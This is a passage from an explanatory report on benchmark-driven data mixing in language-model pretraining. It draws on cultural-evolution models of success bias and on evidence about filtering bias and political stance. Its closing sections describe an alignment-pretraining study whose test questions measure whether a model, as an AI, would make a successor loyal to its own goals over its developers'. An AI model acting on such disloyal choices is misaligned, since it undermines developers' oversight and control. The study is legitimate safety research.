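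In one of O'Connor's settings, the luckiest risky laboratory succeeds 38% of the time. If each success earns five units, that laboratory averages 1.9 units per round, more than twice the 0.8 of a conservative one. Students who inherit its success rate also average 1.9 units, but students who each draw a new rate at random average only about 0.58, less than the conservative laboratories. O'Connor found that selection can favour risky science when students inherit its success, but works against it when they do not.

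A developer can copy a proxy model's data mixture exactly, which a novice can't do with a hunter's technique, but the mixture may still have a different effect on a larger model. For example, a very small model may gain most from simple, repetitive text, while a large one can learn from difficult text.

Olmix measured this risk by testing proxies of different sizes. The rankings from million-parameter proxies had a correlation of only 0.73 with those from billion-parameter models. The correlation was 0.90 for the 30-million-parameter proxies that Chen and colleagues chose.

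If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that the small models rank about 77% of randomly chosen pairs of mixtures correctly, and 0.90 means about 86%. Pairs of good mixtures are harder to rank because their scores are closer together. The merged models in the DeMix experiments were also less accurate at ranking good mixtures against each other.

The model's design helps explain the poor result at a million parameters. The model represents each of 100,352 possible tokens with only 16 numbers, compared with 256 in the 30-million-parameter model. The table of these numbers has 1.6 million entries, which takes up nearly all of the model's parameters and leaves very few for learning how tokens fit together.

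This result conflicts with RegMix less than it seems to. RegMix reported using million-parameter proxies and found a rank correlation of 0.97 with billion-parameter models. But Chen and colleagues examined RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" model is closer to 15 million parameters, a size that did well in their own tests. A developer who built proxies from the paper's description, without checking the code, could have copied the method and missed something that made it work.

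Larger proxies are the obvious remedy, and some projects can have enough compute for them. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues trained each 30-million-parameter proxy on 3 billion tokens, so 75 of them used about 7% of the compute needed to train a single 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Making the proxies ten times larger and training them on ten times as much text would take almost seven times as much compute as that final model, so it would make sense only for a much bigger final run.

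Better predictions at small scale do not always produce better large models. Chen and colleagues predicted proxy scores more accurately by fitting separate formulas for mathematics, code and question answering than by fitting one formula for the overall average. But the resulting billion-parameter models were no better, at 0.777 bits per byte against 0.774 with the single formula.

### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

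The ranking of mixtures can change with scale even without any noise. Some mixing methods assume that loss falls as a power of the number of tokens. In an invented case, let p be the share of domain A, let the rest of the text come from domain B, and let R be the length of the run in billions of tokens. Suppose the loss is

(Rp)^(−0.5) + (R(1 − p))^(−0.25).

The first term falls quickly as the model trains on more of domain A, so after a while there is little left to gain there. The second falls more slowly, and more text from domain B remains useful for longer. The table compares two mixtures:

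| Share of domain A | Loss after 10 billion tokens | Loss after 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.113 | 0.260 |
| 35% | 1.161 | 0.252 |

The mixture with 55% of domain A is nearly the best possible for the short training run, but it does worse than the other mixture in the long one. More proxy runs at 10 billion tokens would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

It is unclear whether this happens often in practice. The high rank correlations suggest that small models are usually a good guide to models of up to a billion parameters. But DoReMi selected quite different web text when its proxy model grew from 280 million to a billion parameters, and in the BETR experiments larger runs did better with milder filtering. Shukor and colleagues' two scaling laws allow for either possibility.

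Chen and colleagues train the large model on the mixture chosen with the proxies, without adjusting it for scale. They compared their design choices on models of up to a billion parameters and list tests at larger scales as future work. A developer could also train proxies at several sizes and see whether the best mixture shifts steadily in one direction as model size increases.

The best usable mixture changes with the length of the training run, even if the value of each kind of text does not. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens never runs out of science text, but a large model might. In the earlier example with 150 billion tokens of science text, the repetition cap limited science to 60% of a one-trillion-token run. In a six-trillion-token run, it would limit science to 10%.

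Chen and colleagues set the cap for a run of six trillion tokens, although they trained their test models on only 100 billion. They applied it only when choosing the final mixture, and let the proxies train on mixtures that would be impossible in the full run. This scored 0.765 bits per byte. Applying the cap to the proxies as well gave a worse result, 0.786, probably because the proxies then covered fewer of the possible mixtures.

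### How copying the best can lose good ideas

Copying the best performer can eliminate a good new technique before it spreads. Crema and Lake simulated a population in which one innovator has a better technique than everyone else. Each person's visible payoff equals their technique's true value plus random noise. Everyone then copies the person with the highest visible payoff, unless their own is higher.

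In one of their settings, the common technique has an average payoff of 1, the new one has an average payoff of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the innovator gets the highest payoff, everybody copies the new technique. Otherwise even the innovator abandons it, and it disappears. With 10 other people, the chance of losing it in the first round works out at about 34%. With 100, it is about 68%, because the highest payoff among 100 people using the common technique averages around 3.5, above the innovator's average of 3.

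So having more people to copy can make learning worse. When Crema and Lake let people compare themselves with only one randomly chosen person, the new technique survived more often, and group size made little difference. They suggest that small groups can act as "cultural incubators", in which an innovation survives long enough to spread. Averaging the payoffs of everyone who uses a technique also reduces the effect of luck, but earlier work they cite shows that this favours rare techniques, including bad ones.

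Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied the loss of variety in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each community has 20 to 200 scientists, who try to explain an artificial world with three to eight variables. The world contains patches of regular structure surrounded by random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network trained on the scientist's own experiments and on data that others share.

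Scientists whose theories fit poorly are more likely to copy parts of someone else's. The stronger the success bias, the more they prefer theories that appear to fit best. The scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, which Louis and Dubova call its perceived success. Because Louis and Dubova created the artificial world, they could also measure each theory's actual success by testing it on fresh data.

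Perceived success was higher than actual success even without copying, and the gap widened as the world became more complex. It was also wider in communities with the strongest success bias than in those with the weakest. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because Louis and Dubova describe perceived success as an absolute error and actual success as a percentage error, but the changes in actual success are easier to assess.

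Strong success bias made the theories within a community much more alike, with a typical distance of 5.5 between their predictions, compared with 20.7 under weak success bias. It had almost no effect on the average quality of theories, but it made the worst ones better and the best ones worse. Compared with communities that had no success bias, the median error among the worst quarter of theories fell from 168 to 114. Among the best quarter it rose from 68 to 88, even in communities that were good at recognizing sound theories. Copying helped the weakest scientists catch up, but it left fewer different ideas that might have led to a better theory.

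The simulation that most resembles benchmark tuning used an optimizer to find the social habits that maximized perceived success. The optimizer selected strong success bias and the most flexible theories, which can fit the noise in their own data. Compared with communities that had randomly chosen habits, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

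These results depend on several assumptions. Every scientist in a community follows the same copying strategy, holds one theory at a time and reasons only by fitting data. All the artificial worlds have the same general structure. Louis and Dubova acknowledge that their findings may not apply much to real science, where nobody knows the structure of the world or the limits of scientists' theories in advance.

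Data mixing also differs from the simulation in two ways that should reduce the problem. The simulated scientists judge theories on the same data they used to build them, while developers normally test models on questions kept out of training. With a method such as Olmix, developers also choose all the proxy mixtures before scoring any of them, so an early high score cannot influence which others they try. Methods that search in several rounds, such as CLIMB, offer less of this protection.

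Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the search concentrates on one region from the start. Centring the proxy mixtures on an earlier optimum gave 0.763 bits per byte, almost the same as the 0.765 from centring them on the natural distribution. Centring them on a deliberately bad mixture gave 0.797, so the search did not fully recover from a bad starting point.

Losing exceptional ideas may also matter less to a single developer. Louis and Dubova suggest that success bias suits problems where avoiding failures matters more than finding an outstanding solution. A developer about to start an expensive training run may reasonably prefer a reliably good mixture. The loss could matter more to the field as a whole, because other developers could have adopted a better mixture once someone had found it.

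### Whether optimized mixtures narrow what models read

Within one corpus, optimization can concentrate the training data heavily in one source. When DoReMi reweighted the Pile, the chance that two randomly chosen tokens both came from general web pages rose from about 1% to 37%. But general web pages cover a wide range of subjects and styles, while the scientific papers they replaced are fairly uniform. The data became less varied by source, but it is unclear whether its content did too.

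Some narrowing may be deliberate and useful. Chen and colleagues found that when they divided web text by topic, proxy runs that left out some topics led to better mixtures than runs that included every topic. They suggest that the best mixtures exclude topics with little value for the benchmarks, such as adult content. With carefully chosen sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, however, including everything worked better.

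The penalty and the repetition cap both limit narrowing, but neither directly rewards variety. The natural distribution may contain little of some kinds of text, and a developer with an almost unlimited supply of useful text would rarely reach the cap.

Developers could also come to use more similar mixtures, particularly if they share corpora, topic labels, formulas and benchmarks. De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation vs Serendipity in Ranking Dynamics*, simulated 250 people choosing among 100 activities. When people chose new activities only by imitation, everybody ended up doing the same one. In about 20% of the simulations, that activity had below-average value to society.

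The people in this model copy whatever is popular, and popularity also raises their payoffs, so the model does not describe payoff-biased copying. It may still fit shared research tools fairly well, because a benchmark becomes more useful as more developers report results on it, even if a less popular one would measure something more important.

Wettig and colleagues used the same corpus and procedure for MMLU and HellaSwag and obtained very different mixtures. Developers with different aims could therefore use the same tools and still train on different data. Their mixtures are more likely to converge if they all aim at the same few benchmarks.

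The studies discussed here do not measure whether developers' corpora have become more alike. Researchers could test this by labelling corpora from several developers and years with the same set of topics and formats, then checking whether the mixtures grow more similar over time. They would also need to compare the text within each domain, because two corpora that are each 20% science text might contain very different authors, opinions and styles of explanation.

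## How traits nobody selected spread with success

A hitchhiking trait spreads alongside whatever brings success, without contributing to it. Simple arithmetic shows how far it can spread among people or in a corpus, and what would stop it.

### Copying the whole person

In their 1985 book on cultural evolution, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed indirect bias, in which learners judge a trait by the success of the person who has it. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2023) gives the example of a table tennis player who copies the grip of whoever scored more points. But the winner may have won through quick footwork, and the grip may not suit the rest of the copier's game. Boyd and Richerson suggested that even harmful traits can spread widely if indirect bias is strong enough.

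*Model 4* simulates hitchhiking by giving each of 10,000 people a second trait. The first is again either A, which earns 1.1, or B, which earns 1. The second is either X or Y and has no effect on earnings. Learners still favour demonstrators in proportion to payoff, but now copy both traits from the same person.

At the start, 1% of people have A. In the main run, 95% of them also have X, compared with 5% of the people with B, so X begins at about 6% of the population. After 150 generations, almost everyone has A and about 95% have X, even though X never increased anyone's payoff.

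X needs two conditions to spread like this. If A and X start out unrelated, the share of X only drifts at random. If they start out together but A has no payoff advantage, neither trait increases. The change in X's share in each generation is

change in X = change in A × (share of X among people with A − share of X among people with B).

In the main run, the difference in brackets is 0.9. As A rises by 99 percentage points, X rises by about 89.

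The simulation assumes that A and X start out together. *Model 4* suggests that this could happen by chance in a small population. Egozi and Ram's model suggests that it could also happen when people prefer demonstrators whom others have already copied, because early choices then attract later ones and luck has more influence on what spreads. One much-copied hunter could pass on both his arrows and his haircut to so many people that the two usually occur together.

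### When hitchhiking stops

X stops spreading once everybody has A, because payoffs no longer differ. It stays common, though, since nobody gains by dropping it.

Hitchhiking also weakens if learners copy the two traits from different people. *Model 4* does not simulate this, but it is easy to add. Suppose some learners choose a second demonstrator, again by payoff, from whom to copy the second trait. If 10% of learners do so, the difference in brackets shrinks by 10% each generation. Ignoring random drift, the final shares are:

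| Learners who copy the two traits from different people | Final share of X |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 62% |
| One in ten | 9% |
| All | 6% |

Even occasional separate copying has a large effect because A takes about 48 generations to reach half the population. If one learner in ten copies separately, less than 1% of the original difference remains by then.

*Model 4* leaves as an exercise whether a harmful trait can hitchhike too. It can, and it can remain common for a long time even if selection eventually removes it. Suppose X lowers its bearer's payoff by 0.03, so that people with both A and X earn 1.07, which is still more than the 1 earned by people with B and Y. If nobody has A without X, X spreads to everyone. In the main run, however, 5% of the people with A have Y, and they earn the most, at 1.10. X then rises from 6% to about 54% over about 90 generations and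 falls to about 7% by generation 200.

One objection is that people may not copy so crudely. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* argues that if blind copying rules kept producing harmful behaviour, more sophisticated ones would probably replace them, but it allows that crude rules might survive because people are limited in what they can work out.

### The same arithmetic for a corpus

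For a data mixture, the counterpart of a demonstrator's success in attracting copiers is the growth of a domain. Let pᵢ be domain i's old share of the corpus, p*ᵢ its new share, and zᵢ the fraction of its text that has some trait. The ratio wᵢ = p*ᵢ/pᵢ measures how much the domain has grown, so a domain that doubles its share has a ratio of 2. The fraction of the whole corpus with the trait then changes by

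Σ p*ᵢzᵢ − Σ pᵢzᵢ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ),

where the covariance counts each domain in proportion to its old share. It is positive if the domains that grow tend to have more of the trait, and negative if they tend to have less. The formula holds because the average ratio, Σ pᵢwᵢ, is the sum of the new shares, which is 1. The covariance is therefore Σ pᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ pᵢzᵢ, and pᵢwᵢ equals p*ᵢ.

This is a form of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of any trait, including traits that do not cause the selection.

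In an invented example, the trait is that a passage judges somebody's conduct to be right or wrong. A developer doubles the share of science text because it improves exam scores, and makes room by cutting personal blogs:

| Domain | Old share | New share | Ratio | Passages with moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| News | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Science | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

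The average in the old corpus is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.49. In the new one it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41. The covariance gives the same difference of −0.08. Blogs contribute 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.49) = −0.022, news contributes nothing, and science contributes 0.2 × (2 − 1) × (0.2 − 0.49) = −0.058. Moral judgements have become rarer, although the developer looked only at exam scores.

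The same change would have made moral judgements more common if science text contained more of them than blogs, and would have left the average unchanged if the two contained equally many. The average can't change by more than the share of text reassigned times the difference between the highest and lowest domains. That difference is 0.4 in this example, so a search that reassigned 13% of the tokens, as in the Olmix experiment, could change the average for such a trait by at most about five percentage points. For the 41% that Wettig and colleagues' MMLU mixture reassigned, the limit would be about 16 points.

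So far the text within each domain has stayed the same. If developers also replace some of it, the full Price equation adds a second term, Σ p*ᵢ × (change in zᵢ). Suppose a filter favours textbook-like pages and halves the frequency of moral judgements in science text from 0.2 to 0.1. The corpus average then falls by another 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 0.37. Methods that select individual documents can change a trait's frequency even when every domain keeps its share.

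Developers could prevent the change, much as learners can prevent it by copying traits separately. To keep the average at 0.49 with the new shares, they would have to choose science text in which 40% of passages contain moral judgements. But they would first need to suspect that the trait matters and label the text for it, and they might not find enough suitable science text.

Without such a deliberate effort, the association may last longer in a corpus than among people. Learners who copy from several people gradually break up accidental combinations of traits, as the earlier table shows, but a web page's facts, tone and opinions stay together however often developers reweight it. No source cited here makes this comparison.

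The calculation describes the training text, and a model trained on that text won't necessarily change in the same proportion. Even at the lower share, a one-trillion-token run would contain 300 billion tokens of personal blogs, which may be enough for the model to learn how bloggers judge people. The model might still judge people that way when a prompt resembles a blog, and post-training could further change its behaviour as an assistant. Only experiments on models can show how much a change in the corpus affects their answers.

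### When success itself favours selfishness

A hitchhiking trait has no effect on the success that spreads it, but a value can also spread because it raises what people measure as success. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) tested this in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, using games in which players earned more by letting others bear the cost of cooperating.

In the first part of the experiment, 200 people, mostly students, played four different 20-round games in groups of five. Before a round, players could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information about the previous one. Most requests were of two kinds. Some players, whom the researchers called frequency-based learners, looked at what all four of the others had chosen. Others, called success-based learners, looked at the choices and earnings of two people.

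A month later, 160 of them returned. The researchers formed 16 groups of frequency-based learners, eight groups of success-based learners and eight mixed groups, then had them play the games again in a different setting. The game that matters here is a social dilemma. In the first part's version, a cooperator's average payoff was 60p − 20 and a defector's was 60p, where p is the fraction of the group that cooperates. This gives:

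| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | – | 200 |
| 4 | 28 | 48 | 160 |
| 3 | 16 | 36 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 80 |
| 1 | −8 | 12 | 40 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 8 points and gives the other four a total of 48. But within any group, each defector earns 20 points more than each cooperator. Van den Berg and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every payoff, so players could not easily tell from a single round which choice earned more. In the second part, they multiplied all these amounts by 1.5.

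In the first round, 36% of frequency-based learners and 35% of success-based learners cooperated. Over the whole game, groups of frequency-based learners cooperated significantly more than groups of success-based learners (p = 0.013) and earned more on average. The mixed groups were in between.

The difference comes from how the players used the information. Success-based learners tended to switch when they saw the other choice earn more, and defection usually earned more. Frequency-based learners who had cooperated were more likely to continue if many others were cooperating. Simulated groups that followed simplified versions of these rules showed a similar gap in cooperation.

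The researchers grouped people by how they already preferred to learn, so the two types could differ in other ways. The two types started out equal, which makes it less likely that one was more generous but does not rule out differences that appear only during play. The sorting was also loose, because the eight success-based groups needed 40 people and only 23 had mostly looked at success information in all three games where players affected one another's earnings.

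The instructions may also have mattered. Players were told that one of two companies performed better and that information about others' profits could help them find out which. In the dilemma, the selfish choice was the company that earned its investors more. Players also learned the rules and took a short quiz before the game, but some may still have seen it as a search for the better company rather than a choice between their own interests and the group's.

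### Success information in public-goods games

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, varied what players could see instead of grouping them by their habits. They used public-goods games, in which each player could contribute between 0 and 20 units per round to a fund that benefits the whole group.

In one condition, 288 people received no information between rounds. In the others, players saw different kinds of information about the behaviour or success of others. Each version that used information from within the group had 48 people, and each social learning treatment had 24. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see how successful individuals had behaved. By the final round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every condition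 with information, and zero in five of the eight social learning treatments.

The researchers concluded that players preferred copying successful people, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour. But contributions can move towards the group's average without any copying. Even among the 288 players who received no information, those who had contributed less than their groupmates tended to contribute more next time. Burton-Chellew and colleagues describe this as regression to the mean. It happens partly because a player who gives nothing can only give the same or more in the next round. Someone who saw only the contributions might mistake this for conformity.

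*A preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours* (Burton-Chellew and D'Amico, 2021) reports a later experiment with 489 participants that also found a preference for learning from success. Players learned to cooperate less even when they could see others cooperating at a stable, high level.

This doesn't prove that the players became more selfish. Burton-Chellew and D'Amico think their participants wanted to earn more from the start but were confused by the game at first. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) make a similar argument from 237 public-goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. On this account, contributions fall because people work out how to earn more, while their values stay the same. Their behaviour still becomes less helpful to others, but changing the instructions might have had the same effect even if they had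 nobody to copy.

Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, people played a dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Those who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to the choice of a neighbour who had earned more, but this made no difference to overall cooperation. A thesis, *Social learning and cooperative behaviour*, found that payoff bias had more influence than conformity or prestige bias, but that all social learning had a small effect compared with other factors. Copying success therefore does not reliably reduce cooperation, even when defecting earns more.

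### Whose payoffs count

The selfish choice spreads in these games because players compare individual earnings, which do not reflect how much a choice reduces everyone else's earnings. A defector who earns 48 points looks more successful than a cooperator who earns 28, although the group's total would be 40 points higher if the defector cooperated.

Comparing payoffs across groups can reverse the result. Suppose one group of five has four cooperators and another group of five has one. With the payoffs in the table, each defector earns 20 points more than each cooperator in the same group. But across both groups, the five cooperators earn an average of 20.8 and the five defectors earn 19.2, because most of the cooperators are in the group that earns more. Someone who compares payoffs only within their own group would copy a defector, but they would copy a cooperator if they compared the averages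 across both groups.

People may copy the norms of more successful groups. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* describes work by Boyd and Richerson in which such copying can, under a range of conditions, spread norms that burden individuals but benefit the group. This may help explain how early Christian norms of mutual aid spread. People can also care how someone became successful, and *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* models learners who consider whether a person earned high payoffs by socially approved means. Copying success can therefore favour generosity or selfishness, depending on what people count as success.

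### Whether a benchmark average has a similar gap

No source cited here applies these experiments to data mixtures, so what follows is inference. In one respect, a benchmark average is more like a comparison of groups than of individuals, because developers score a model trained on the whole mixture. If more science text improves exam answers but harms story completion, both effects influence how much weight science text gets, as long as both tasks are in the average.

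The average leaves out people affected by the model's answers unless a task measures the effect on them. This omission alone does not favour selfishness. A model that learns more chemistry from its training text can score higher without making anybody worse off, whereas a defector's advantage in the dilemma depends on others providing public benefits. For a closer parallel, the score would have to reward behaviour that harms people the average leaves out.

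Overconfidence might be an example. Suppose a model trained on one mixture gives the reference answer "Paris" a probability of 1/4, while training on another mixture would make it begin with "I'm not sure" 10% of the time. If this lowers the probability of every other opening by the same proportion, "Paris" falls to 0.225 and takes about 0.15 more bits to encode, or 0.03 more bits per byte. A search that minimizes bits per byte would select the first mixture, although the warning might have helped a user who relies on a wrong answer.

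The effect may be tiny. Benchmark prompts often include solved examples that give direct answers, which makes a model unlikely to express doubt whatever its training mixture. In a long reference solution, the added loss from a less probable opening is also averaged over many more bytes. Developers could use their existing proxy models to check whether the mixtures with the best scores also make expressions of doubt less probable on questions the models get wrong.

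## Whether benchmark-driven mixing changes expressed values

Choosing a data mixture for its benchmark scores can change the values a model expresses only if the new mixture changes which viewpoints the corpus contains, the new corpus produces a different pretrained model, and the difference survives post-training. There is good evidence that developers can alter a model's behaviour by adding text for that purpose, and that some of the effect survives post-training. There is much less evidence that mixtures chosen for benchmark scores contain different viewpoints. No published study seems to have traced the effect through all three steps. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues warn that a mixture dominated by narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, but they don't measure this.

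### Whose text survives curation

Filters remove some people's writing much more often than other people's. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the person or organization behind them. They used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and countries, then ran a page from each site through ten filters that developers had used for GPT-3, LLaMA and other early models.

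One filter, a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from legal sites. Jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages and counsellors 16%. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Self-described atheists lost only 16%, perhaps because they tend to write in long paragraphs. Lucy and colleagues found that in some of the most heavily filtered groups, the pages with low scores for English were mostly lists of products. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the form of the text rather than its opinions.

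Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. They expected to find little of it, since benchmarks influence how developers curate text and draw on sources such as academic exams. Their software gave these estimates:

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled as African American Language |
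|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, with little filtering | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Filtering FineWeb for educational pages, which produced FineWeb-Edu, reduced the share by a factor of about 30. But the software's labels are unreliable. Native speakers checked the documents from another corpus that the software was most sure about, and found features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of the fall in FineWeb-Edu may come from removing such lists.

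Developers have used benchmark scores to choose between two of these corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes trial models that a team trained on 350 billion tokens from each. As in Kim and colleagues' comparison, FineWeb-Edu did better on exam benchmarks and DCLM on HellaSwag. After testing several ratios, the team favoured 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Assuming that documents in the two corpora are about equally long, the estimates in the table suggest that this mixture would contain a little under half as much African American Language as DCLM alone, as a side effect of choosing by score.

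Filters can also single out groups their designers didn't mean to target. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to remove hateful or sexual text. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The comparison between groups covers only flagged sentences, so it doesn't show how likely a filter is to remove a mention of either group overall. These filters are also meant to reduce harm rather than raise benchmark scores.

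*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a method closer to benchmark tuning, in which classifiers select text that resembles a chosen set of good examples. The classifiers picked up unrelated features, such as document length, and some captured undesirable features even when the examples came from the target benchmarks. Classifiers could pick up an opinion or a tone in the same way, but the experiments don't measure either.

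There is strong evidence that curation changes whose text a corpus contains, but weaker evidence that it changes the opinions in it, because dialect, occupation and document length are at best indirect signs of what people think.

### When a change of topic changes the balance of opinion

As the covariance formula for hitchhiking traits implies, reweighting changes the balance of opinion on an issue only if the growing domains contain a different balance from the shrinking ones. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, provide a simple way to measure that balance. They count the documents that support a policy, S, and those that oppose it, O, and calculate

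stance = (S − O) / (S + O).

The result runs from −1, where every document that takes a side is opposed, to 1, where every such document is in favour.

In an invented example, 400 documents in a corpus take a side on environmental protection. Of these, 100 are about science, and 90% of them are in favour. The other 300 are about politics, and 60% of them are in favour. Wettig and colleagues' topic mixture for MMLU multiplied the share of science by about 6.4 and the share of politics by about 1.2. Applying those factors gives:

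| Mixture | Science: for / against | Politics: for / against | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 10 | 180 / 120 | 0.35 |
| Tuned for MMLU | 577 / 64 | 219 / 146 | 0.58 |

The corpus now favours environmental protection more strongly, although the developer only wanted better exam scores. Nobody has published the real balance of opinion within WebOrganizer's 24 topics, so it is unclear whether the actual mixture would cause a similar shift.

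Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from across the training corpora of three models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, leaving out code and mathematics. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
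| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, last part of pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Another language model judged where the documents stood on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. All four pretraining corpora leaned the same way on every issue, and the correlation between their stances averaged 0.96. Ceron and colleagues infer that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political direction.

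The two OLMo collections fit that view. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 and contains less political text, but its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text is nearly the same. Curation may still affect how strongly a corpus leans. On liberal economic policy, the stance in The Pile and RefinedWeb was about twice as strong as in the OLMo collections. But all these corpora differ in both sources and curation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reweighting.

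### Whether models share the opinions in their training text

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. For example, one proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each. Combining the answers gave a stance on the same eight issues, which they compared with the stances in the training data:

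| Model | Training data | Correlation over eight issues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average correlation is 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, so a single unusual issue can change it considerably. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia, which often gave invalid answers. Five of the seven rows also come from one model family, so they are not seven independent tests.

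The similarity between corpora is a bigger problem. If two corpora correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates at 0.90 with the one it trained on, the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.74 or more, and the figure could well be higher. So a model's stances would resemble those of a corpus it had never encountered. English-language writers may favour the same policies wherever developers collect their text. The language model that judged the documents may also share some of the tested models' leanings, which could raise the correlations further.

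A correlation also doesn't show how much a model would change if the corpus did. If every stance in a model were half as strong as in its training data, the correlation would still be perfect. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish causation. To establish it, researchers have to change the training text and compare the resulting models.

### Changing the text on purpose

In a 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on partisan text. Ceron and colleagues list this experiment among several studies in which researchers slightly shifted a model's political leaning.

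Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and controlled the text throughout pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected text, and varied only the text about artificial intelligence (AI). For two models, they added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI behaves well or badly in a high-stakes situation. For another, they used word lists to find text about AI, including stories about malevolent machines, and replaced it with other text.

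They tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, they had generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
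|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI replaced | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, even on questions without matching documents. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not extend to those questions, possibly because the ordinary text already contained plenty of badly behaved machines.

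Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the text, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip. Their error bars cover variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it might explain a rise from 45% to 51%.

The added documents directly concerned the behaviour being tested, because they described how an AI behaves and the researchers then asked a model to act as one. A developer who replaces fashion pages with science pages does not intervene in that behaviour as directly.

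Replacing the text about AI is a closer parallel, because it mostly changed the topic. The word lists flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, slightly less than the 13% of tokens that the Olmix experiment reassigned. The share of bad choices fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which suggests that removing a topic can change what a model expresses about it. But the removal was deliberate, and one of the lists specifically targeted negative portrayals. A fully incidental example would require a search that cut text about family life because it didn't help with exams, and researchers who then asked the model what adult children owe their parents.

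### What post-training overwrites

Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers, on 2.15 million conversations, and then preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one, on 270,000 pairs. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training.

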